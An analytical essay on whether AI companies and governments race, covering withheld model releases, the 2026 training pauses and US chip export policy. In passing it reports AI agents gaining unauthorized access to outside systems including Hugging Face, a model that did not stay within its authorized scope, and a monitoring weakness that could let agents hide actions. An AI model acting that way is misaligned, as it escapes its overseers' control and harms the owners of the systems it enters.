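Google's chatbot, first called Meena, began as a side project of the engineer Daniel De Freitas. According to Fox Business, his team wanted to release it, at least in a limited form as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, but Google's leaders refused because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the transformer, joined the project, which the team renamed LaMDA. He and De Freitas tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and asked for a public demonstration, but executives repeatedly turned them down. Apart from limited trials, Google held the technology back for more than two years, until it opened Bard to the public in March 2023.

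Rivals knew the technology existed. Google had described Meena in a 2020 paper, and Pichai presented two recorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's conference in May 2021. Pichai asked Shazeer and De Freitas, who knew better than anyone what Google was withholding, to stay but would not promise a release. They left in late 2021 as a result and founded Character, which lets users talk to imitations of famous people such as Socrates. A company that holds back can therefore create rivals, because the employees most eager to release a product may leave and build it elsewhere. It's less clear that Character gained anything lasting at Google's expense.

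OpenAI clearly took advantage of Google's restraint. ChatGPT still dominated the market for chatbot apps long after that restraint had ended. This meets the strict definition of exploitation. But nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI launched ChatGPT because Google was waiting, and Altman hurried because of a rumor about Anthropic.

Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Kantrowitz in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that Google's leaders always had public relations in mind, while OpenAI mostly didn't care about it. If he's right, OpenAI might have launched even if Google had already done so. Nemade is also convinced that Google would have kept holding the technology back if OpenAI hadn't forced it to act.

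### The first Claude

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, though Reuters puts this in early 2022. Anthropic was about a year old and had roughly 50 employees. Amodei worried about the consequences of releasing the model and chose to keep testing it internally. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, after a delay of more than six months.

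In February 2026, Amodei gave a fuller reason on a podcast. NDTV quotes him as saying Anthropic feared an early release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely. If an early release would have started a race, the decision to wait delayed it by about three months, going by Perrigo's dates.

Rumors about Anthropic's chatbot may have undone some of that. If they led OpenAI to abandon its earlier idea of launching ChatGPT in March 2023, they brought the launch forward by three or four months. But there is no sign that Altman knew Anthropic had decided to wait. He seems to have been trying to preempt a launch he expected, rather than exploiting Anthropic's restraint.

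Anthropic's secrecy made this kind of mistake likely. OpenAI could not match a delay it didn't know about, and rumors of a finished chatbot looked like a reason to hurry. Announcing the delay might have reassured Altman, but it would also have revealed to every competitor that a much better chatbot was possible. Amodei said on the podcast that a couple of other companies could already see how powerful the models were, so keeping the secret may have had little benefit.

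### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted software makers to test their products with it before attackers had anything similar (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026).

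Anthropic intended to withhold such capabilities from the public only temporarily. The blog of WaveSpeedAI, a vendor, quotes the company as saying that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available but eventually aimed to offer "Mythos-class models at scale." The blog also lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the partners, so one of Anthropic's closest rivals could use the model while most of Anthropic's customers could not. On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The unofficial site mythos.one reports that Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while trusted partners get a version called Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

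According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 Pro scored almost the same as Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI could not have trained and tested GPT-5.5 Pro in 16 days, so Anthropic's announcement could only have affected the model's release date or terms of access. The similar score for general ability also doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 Pro was as good at breaking into software, the ability that made Anthropic cautious.

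OpenAI already had the highest-scoring public model before April, so taking first place again was not a new gain. It later limited access to GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, so the limit is weak evidence that OpenAI was following Anthropic's example.

### Did the companies have other reasons to wait?

Pichai has said that Google's chatbot wasn't ready, still had many problems, and would probably have launched a few months later anyway, NDTV reported in October 2025. In The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he presents the delay as a choice Google made for safety reasons. When employees asked in December 2022 why Google wasn't releasing LaMDA, he and Jeff Dean spoke of "reputational risk," according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

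The chatbot had faults, and some versions recommended restaurants that didn't exist. But Google told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Fox Business, that it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect, because there was so much excitement about chatbots. Google's standard for a finished product had evidently changed. Reputation therefore seems the better explanation, especially since Google employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users had coaxed it into supporting Hitler. A chatbot that summarized news articles could also worsen Google's long-running disputes with publishers.

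Publicity is a more plausible motive for the two restrictions that companies announced. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that some researchers dismissed OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 as a stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, which is normal for a product launch, and The Next Web blamed this for a burst of stories about an AI too dangerous to release. Even Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute copied the staged release, questioned "all the fanfare." But most of the attention came on the first day, and a wish for publicity doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the full model for another nine months.

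*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of Mythos Preview, its first for a model it wasn't selling. Warnings about the model's power may have impressed customers as well as security experts. Willison, an independent software developer, nonetheless thought the restriction sounded necessary. A desire for publicity can hardly explain the delays to LaMDA or the first Claude, because neither company advertised those delays at the time.

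A shortage of computing power could also be part of why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Unconfirmed reports put its price at $25 and $125, presumably per million input and output tokens. The second figure is about four times what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that expensive to run would be hard to offer to everyone. But Anthropic could have limited demand through price alone, and a shortage doesn't explain why it chose partners that make or protect widely used software.

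### What did waiting cost?

OpenAI lost almost nothing by holding back GPT-2, which it wasn't selling. Anthropic lost at most about nine weeks of general sales by holding back Mythos Preview, and it kept selling its other models.

Amodei called the decision to delay the first Claude "very commercially expensive," according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He has reason to stress the sacrifice, and nobody knows whether an early Claude would have been as popular as ChatGPT, but Anthropic did lose the chance to find out. Claude still had far fewer users than ChatGPT in April 2026, but Anthropic caught up in capability and took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index that November.

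Google lost two leading researchers and its chance to be first. Caution caused only part of its later trouble, though. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* reports that Brin admitted Google had also invested too little in AI after publishing the transformer paper. Fortune (2025) attributes much of Google's strength to resources that OpenAI lacked, including steady profits and its own computing infrastructure. By February 2026, Fortune (2026) was describing Google as a $3.9 trillion company "back on offense."

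A developer that loses the first move can therefore sometimes catch up, at least in capability. But Google was rich enough to survive a late start, and Anthropic may have been lucky. A startup that waited and then ran out of money would be much less well known, so these two recoveries are a poor guide to the risk of holding back.

| Model | What the company held back | What rivals knew | What they did | Exploitation? |
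|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The full model, for almost nine months | OpenAI had announced the restriction | Several copied the staged release; two students and Salesforce released models of similar size | No. Nobody gained a lasting advantage over OpenAI |
| LaMDA | A public chatbot, for more than two years | Google had published and demonstrated the technology | Two of its builders founded Character; OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Yes, judging by the result, but OpenAI's motive is unproven |
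| First Claude | The public release, for more than six months | OpenAI had heard of the chatbot, but apparently not of the delay | OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT | Not shown. Preemption fits better |
| Claude Mythos Preview | General access; Claude Fable 5 followed after nine weeks | Anthropic had announced the restriction | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro 16 days later | No sign of it by November 2026, but a year has not yet passed |

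This record leaves out any case in which a developer quietly cancelled a training run or kept a finished model to itself. Google's delay of LaMDA and Anthropic's delay of the first Claude became famous largely because ChatGPT succeeded in the meantime. If no rival had launched anything, the delays would have drawn little attention, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often rivals benefit.

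## Did the slowdowns of 2026 spread to rivals?

Unlike the companies in the earlier cases, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed training as well as releases in the second half of 2026. Most of these delays came after the companies' AI agents gained unauthorized access to outside systems, including Hugging Face's.

| Date (2026) | What slowed | For how long | Stated reason | What rivals did in the following weeks |
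|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI: internal runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use the internet | Restored in stages | The Hugging Face incident | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 |
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | Time to secure and monitor training | Anthropic said it did not need to pause; Meta and DeepSeek released models |
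| August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Need for more evidence that models behave as intended | The same |
| August 31 (announced) | Anthropic: its riskier training environments | Several weeks | Alignment and security | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra |
| By September 15 | Meta: a model in its Muse series | Unclear | Safety and security | No clear response |
| September 20 | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access | Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5; Google announced Gemini 4 Argon |
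| September 28 (reported) | OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope | Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| November 30 (announced) | Anthropic: pre-training (the first and costliest stage) of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of safety | OpenAI proposed limits on superintelligence; no new pause reported by December 3 |

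### How far did OpenAI and Anthropic slow down?

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it was delaying Astra, a model that might have reached the level of hacking ability the company calls critical. Unlike the staggered release of GPT-5.6, this delay seems to have been OpenAI's own decision. A White House official said the company had volunteered its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

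Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said the company's largest run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and released Astra in early September.

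The September pause covered more of OpenAI's work but was shorter. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. That decision did not necessarily slow research, and OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra ready by November.

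Anthropic had planned to begin pre-training its next frontier model in November but delayed it to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief could copy. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January.

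Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, and 11 days is about 0.4. Since some leads have been as small as 0.3 points, a company could lose first place by delaying even 11 days.

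### What did the leaders say?

At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both favored a pause if every competitor joined it. In a July letter, employees asked the industry to prepare to slow down if necessary, prompting the debate that Zvi describes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. By mid-August, all the frontier companies had signed a "Pacing the Frontier" letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

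Amodei (2026) went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous behavior from the weak models of the time, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Of these steps, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do without its rivals.

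Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. The day before Amodei's essay was published, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had raised the idea of a coordinated pause at a staff meeting, so the essay can't have given him the idea. In a longer statement, described in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he said that pacing did not mean stopping.

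Musk wrote "Dario is right." But he later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward." In July he had proposed a standards body that could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard.

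ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay in releasing a model. Musk supported a general slowdown but did not announce a pause at xAI, so the two executives' positions were a poor guide to what their companies did.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced the training delay and proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and letting companies raise those limits as safety methods improved.

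### Which changes can outsiders measure?

Mathur reports that Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. Most of the first group came from teams that make models more capable or run them, so the move should count as a higher safety level. But Anthropic hasn't said what share of its technical staff these moves involve, and not all of the work is about preventing a catastrophe. The company also fixed more than 18,000 security flaws and built restricted computing clusters to protect its weights and research secrets, which it would want to keep from competitors anyway.

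OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Altman said that before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable, OpenAI now prepares a "safety case," an explicit argument that the run will be safe.

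Both companies have let evaluators in, but Zvi complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither gives them the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The evaluators did this work in a pilot earlier in 2026, so it may have begun before Altman made his promise.

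Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more powerful models, according to UA.News. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore roughly a fifth as long as the one it would accept if its American rivals had to wait too.

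Product releases showed little sign of a slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on September 28 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on October 7, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. OpenAI began introducing a new ChatGPT interface that same day, and Google announced a workplace agent on October 8. Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026), but that doesn't show that Google trained the model more slowly.

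### Did rivals match the pauses or exploit them?

Altman's promise to admit evaluators is the clearest case of matching, because he made it in reply to Amodei and named the same measure. A White House accord in September also encouraged outside oversight, so companies that admit evaluators later may not be following Anthropic.

There is much less evidence that companies matched each other's training pauses. On August 14, four days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced the pause in its riskier training environments. This followed OpenAI's announcement, but also Anthropic's disclosure of incidents involving its own models. Its pre-training delay came two months after OpenAI resumed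 training.

There is also no good evidence that rivals exploited the pauses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts the two companies in its title. But Meta released its open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, three days after OpenAI announced the Astra delay, so the model must have been nearly finished when the delay was announced. The same is probably true of the test model that DeepSeek released on August 21, three days after OpenAI announced its training pause. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September. None of the Chinese developers seems to have announced a slowdown, but these releases don't show that any of them sped up.

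Anthropic and Google released or announced models during OpenAI's 11-day pause. Segreto found a pace of one flagship release every eight days in early 2026. At that pace, an 11-day window would contain about 1.4 releases on average even if nobody reacted to the pause.

Anthropic's large lead in capability in November was short-lived. The company may have gained more with investors, since it sold shares to the public on November 19 while Altman was putting off OpenAI's offering. But Anthropic had been preparing to list before the September pause, and less than a year has passed, so it is too early to tell whether any gain will last.

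The companies' own incidents explain the timing better. OpenAI paused after the July and September incidents, and Anthropic paused some training after reviewing its own incidents. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its August measures as part of a broader tightening, not just a reaction to the breach. The evidence about Astra's abilities partly supports this description, but the July restrictions directly followed the incident.

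Anthropic's November delay is the exception. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to it. But in his September essay he had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If the companies did so, the incident was a common shock, which could make several of them slow down without any of them matching another's slowdown.

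Employees may also spread restraint. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Amodei writes that when recruits join because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. This competition for staff could lead rivals to adopt a safety practice even if neither trusted the other to slow down, but most race models leave it out.

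### Would a freeze help the leaders?

Smaller companies suspect the leaders of trying to protect their position. David Bellamy, a scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, thinks an industry-wide freeze would give the market to whoever had the best model when it began. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, objects that a privately coordinated slowdown would favor the few companies with the most computing power, money and access to customers. Both spoke to NPR for WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

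Four consumers took a similar complaint to court in September, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow development. They argue that the deal breaks antitrust law and will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for.

But the slowdowns so far have mostly been unilateral, which helps rivals that are behind. If Bellamy's institute keeps its speed while a leading company loses six weeks, the gap between them shrinks from six months to about four and a half. His objection applies to a freeze that stops everyone, which nobody has put into effect. The companies also slowed at different times and kept releasing products, which gives little support to the claim that they had agreed to slow down together. That doesn't rule out a private deal, and company leaders did discuss coordination openly. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of it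 would be legally difficult without government support, while Altman said companies could start improving safety without an antitrust exemption.

Regulation could also favor the leaders if they wrote rules that smaller companies found hard to meet. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation over years and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. In October, however, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, so some of the work on AI rules had been private.

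The effect would depend largely on whom the rules covered. Audits might take up a larger share of a small company's budget than a large one's, but a rule that applied only above a certain level of capability would restrain the leaders first.

### Could the companies see and trust each other's pauses?

In an assurance game, a company needs to know when its rival stops and when it starts again. OpenAI apparently announced its two-week August pause only after it ended. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI had made its September pause public by September 25. Almost half of the pause had passed by then. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 but did not disclose this until October 23.

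If a rival had stopped training on September 25 and waited for OpenAI to announce that it was training again, the rival would have been idle for four weeks, and OpenAI would have been training for the last three. OpenAI hadn't promised anyone that it would stay stopped, so it broke no agreement. But in Fudenberg and Koh's models, delays like this can make restraint harder to sustain.

Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay if companies let them report when training stops and starts. But if OpenAI kept its right to approve what testers publish, rivals would still depend on OpenAI's announcements.

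OpenAI paused twice without any promise from its rivals, which neither a prisoner's dilemma nor an assurance game with little trust would predict. It may have thought the danger was high enough to stop alone, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." But the pauses were short enough to do it little harm, and it was under pressure from its staff and the public. OpenAI also still had competitors in mind when it announced the August pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company urgently needed to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

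Amodei's position on whether he would stop if everyone else did is less clear than it was at Davos. In his November essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable." He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, AI's benefits would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first would disappear if every country joined a pause. Zvi wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he wouldn't, better detection and more trust would not lead Anthropic to stop.

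They might still persuade it to slow down. Amodei favors a law against training or deploying models above set capability levels without adequate safeguards. The result would resemble the cooperative outcome in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, where companies advance at the pace of safety research instead of stopping.

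## Do governments act as if they were in a race?

Amodei wants the law to limit how fast companies may build on their most powerful models. A government that believed it was in a race would have reason to refuse such a limit. Race models predict that this government would speed up after a rival's advance, loosen its own safety rules and deny the rival what it needs to catch up. American officials often talk as if they were in a race, and some of their actions fit these predictions. But several of their best-known decisions came before the advance that supposedly prompted them.

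### Which came first?

| Date | American action | Could a rival's advance have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China | Not ChatGPT, which came 54 days later |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, extending chip licenses worldwide | Not R1, which came about a week later |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of President Biden's AI order | Not R1, which came out the same day |
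| January 21, 2025 | Announcement of Stargate, a data center project | Very unlikely, since the plans were older |
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | Possibly R1 |
| July 23, 2025 | AI Action Plan | R1 may have affected its contents, but Trump ordered the plan before markets reacted |
| December 2025 | Permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China | No, since it helps the rival |
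| July 21, 2026 | Threat of sanctions on Chinese developers | Possibly Kimi K3, five days earlier |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting advanced chips remotely | Perhaps in part, but American politics explains the date better |

The October 2022 controls were meant to hold a rival back. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. But no Chinese AI system had just overtaken an American one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the policy to a 2021 report by a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It traces American alarm about China to a 2017 Chinese plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. The controls therefore support the prediction that states deny resources to rivals, but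 not that they do so in response to a rival's recent advance.

The events of January 2025 are easier to misread as reactions to DeepSeek's release of R1. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day R1 came out, but the Republican platform had promised to repeal it the previous July. The next day, the companies behind Stargate said they would invest $500 billion over four years, but construction in Texas had already begun. Trump gave his officials 180 days to write an AI action plan on January 23, before American share prices reacted to R1 on January 27.

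David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that DeepSeek's R1 showed the president had been right to revoke the order. He was defending a decision that Trump had already made. Counting every policy that politicians justified by the market panic would make the reaction to it look stronger than it was, because many of them predated the panic.

Military spending on AI also began to rise too early for ChatGPT to have started the increase. According to Transformer, the Defense Department's budget request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, so it may explain some of the growth.

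### What did follow DeepSeek?

Some governments did react to R1 within weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app, Australia banned it from government devices, and members of Congress from both parties proposed a similar ban. These measures protect data from a foreign company but don't speed up anyone's AI research or slow China's. A government might take them against a foreign app that had nothing to do with AGI. Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to ban trade with China in AI technology was closer to what a race model predicts.

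Congress also held hearings, and in April 2025 a House committee on competition with China accused DeepSeek of spying and of evading export controls. By then, the administration had told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits. This restriction is the most likely example of R1 causing the US to deny China technology. Three months later, in July, the administration said it would allow the sales again, although Chinese developers were still close behind.

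France had planned the Paris summit of February 2025, and chosen action rather than safety as its theme, before the Chinese model R1 was released. The summit nonetheless looked like a turning point because JD Vance, the American vice president, said there that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety." The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, which China signed. The clearest reaction at the summit was to American investment rather than to R1. President Macron announced €109 billion of mostly private investment and compared it, for a country of France's size, to the American Stargate project. Governments that court investors make such announcements in any growing industry, and some of the investors had probably planned to spend the money anyway.

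The AI Action Plan that Trump ordered in January came out in July, titled *Winning the Race*. Its first line describes a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. Trump's officials wanted to speed up the building of data centers, remove regulations, discourage states from regulating AI, and buy more AI for the government, especially the military. They also proposed testing models for dangers to national security and funding research on how models work, which a government interested only in speed would have left out.

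The plan's wording may have mattered in China. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan appeared. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant there said the first line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One remark is weak evidence, but it shows how talk of a race could make a rival less careful even if neither government had changed its research.

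### Did governments loosen their safety rules?

The American federal government acted as if it were in a race when Trump ended the requirement, set by Biden's order, that developers of the most powerful models share their safety test results with the government. But the change came when a new president took office, and no new rival had appeared. If the size of the American lead had driven the policy, the policy should not have reversed on inauguration day, when the lead was the same as the day before.

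Other American politicians were less willing to loosen rules. In July 2025, five months after the alarm over DeepSeek, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. California moved toward stricter rules over the same period. In 2024, the investment company Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a state bill on safety testing, would "let China take the lead on AI." Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September but gave other reasons. A year later, after DeepSeek had released its R1 model, he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 was milder, so signing it doesn't prove that he had become more cautious, but the state did add rules even though Chinese developers had narrowed the gap. New York's RAISE Act, another law on the most capable models, takes effect in January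 2027.

U.S. states are not responsible for national defense, so their laws are weaker evidence about racing than federal policy is. But the federal government has also restrained American companies. In June 2026, it asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, so it may constrain the companies little. The June request is harder to reconcile with a race, because it delayed a leading American developer's model a few weeks before Moonshot released Kimi K3.

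At a summit in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" that called for care, but that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). A government might say this because it is worried about falling behind, or simply because it dislikes international regulation.

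The European Union postponed part of its AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect that July delayed some of them until December 2027 and others, mainly those for AI built into products, until August 2028.

Competitiveness was a stated reason for the package as a whole, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut companies' paperwork and help them innovate. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a delay that summer. The Commission gave a more practical reason for the delay itself, saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Both reasons are believable. A regulator with no foreign rivals would also have lacked the standards, although it might have responded by writing them faster.

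The delay is weak evidence of a race to AGI. It covers rules for particular uses of AI, while the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The amending law also added bans, including one on AI-generated intimate images. European officials seem to have worried mainly about costs to business, a common reason to relax a rule.

### Why sell chips to a rival?

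For a while, American policy went against the prediction that the United States would deny China computing power. This should be the easiest prediction to confirm, since the American lead is much larger in computing power than in capability. In December 2025, after meeting Chinese president Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms that the Commerce Department set a month later. Officials would review each application on its merits rather than refuse by default. Chips shipped to the United States on their way to China would face a 25% tariff. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity that went to American customers.

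David Sacks had argued that winning means the world runs on American technology, and that it is better for Chinese AI to use American chips than to push China into building its own. On this view, selling chips is part of the race. The Biden administration had also spoken of a race but drawn the opposite conclusion. The two positions define winning differently. Selling chips to a close rival is reckless if the prize goes to the first country with AGI and AGI is near, but refusing to sell could be a mistake if the prize is a lasting share of the market. Researchers could therefore count either policy as racing if they let officials define the prize afterward. A Lowy Institute commentary similarly objects that the race metaphor suggests a finish line and a single winner.

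More ordinary explanations also fit. Nvidia stood to earn billions and had lobbied for months. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a strong personal relationship with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The tariff would raise money, and the administration approved the sales during trade talks. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet the administration never allowed Nvidia to sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips. It seems to have wanted the income from older chips while withholding the best ones. Either racing or trade policy could explain that compromise.

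Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that the United States was licensing more buyers but that deliveries to mainland China were negligible. In the quarter that ended on October 25, however, Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of Hopper products, the family that includes the H200. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. According to Financial Express, the company has not explained why or said whether the halt is permanent.

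Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Reuters's report that roughly 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The Chinese government had restricted imports to make companies use domestic processors, while the American government was holding up the same trade for different reasons.

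### The November rule

The American government then moved back toward denying China access to advanced chips. A new rule restricting remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export controls, had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

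Now a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance," a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. The stock waiting in Hong Kong was almost 800 times that number. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, if a data center later starts renting them to Chinese companies. A separate part of the rule requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a high risk of smuggling to China.

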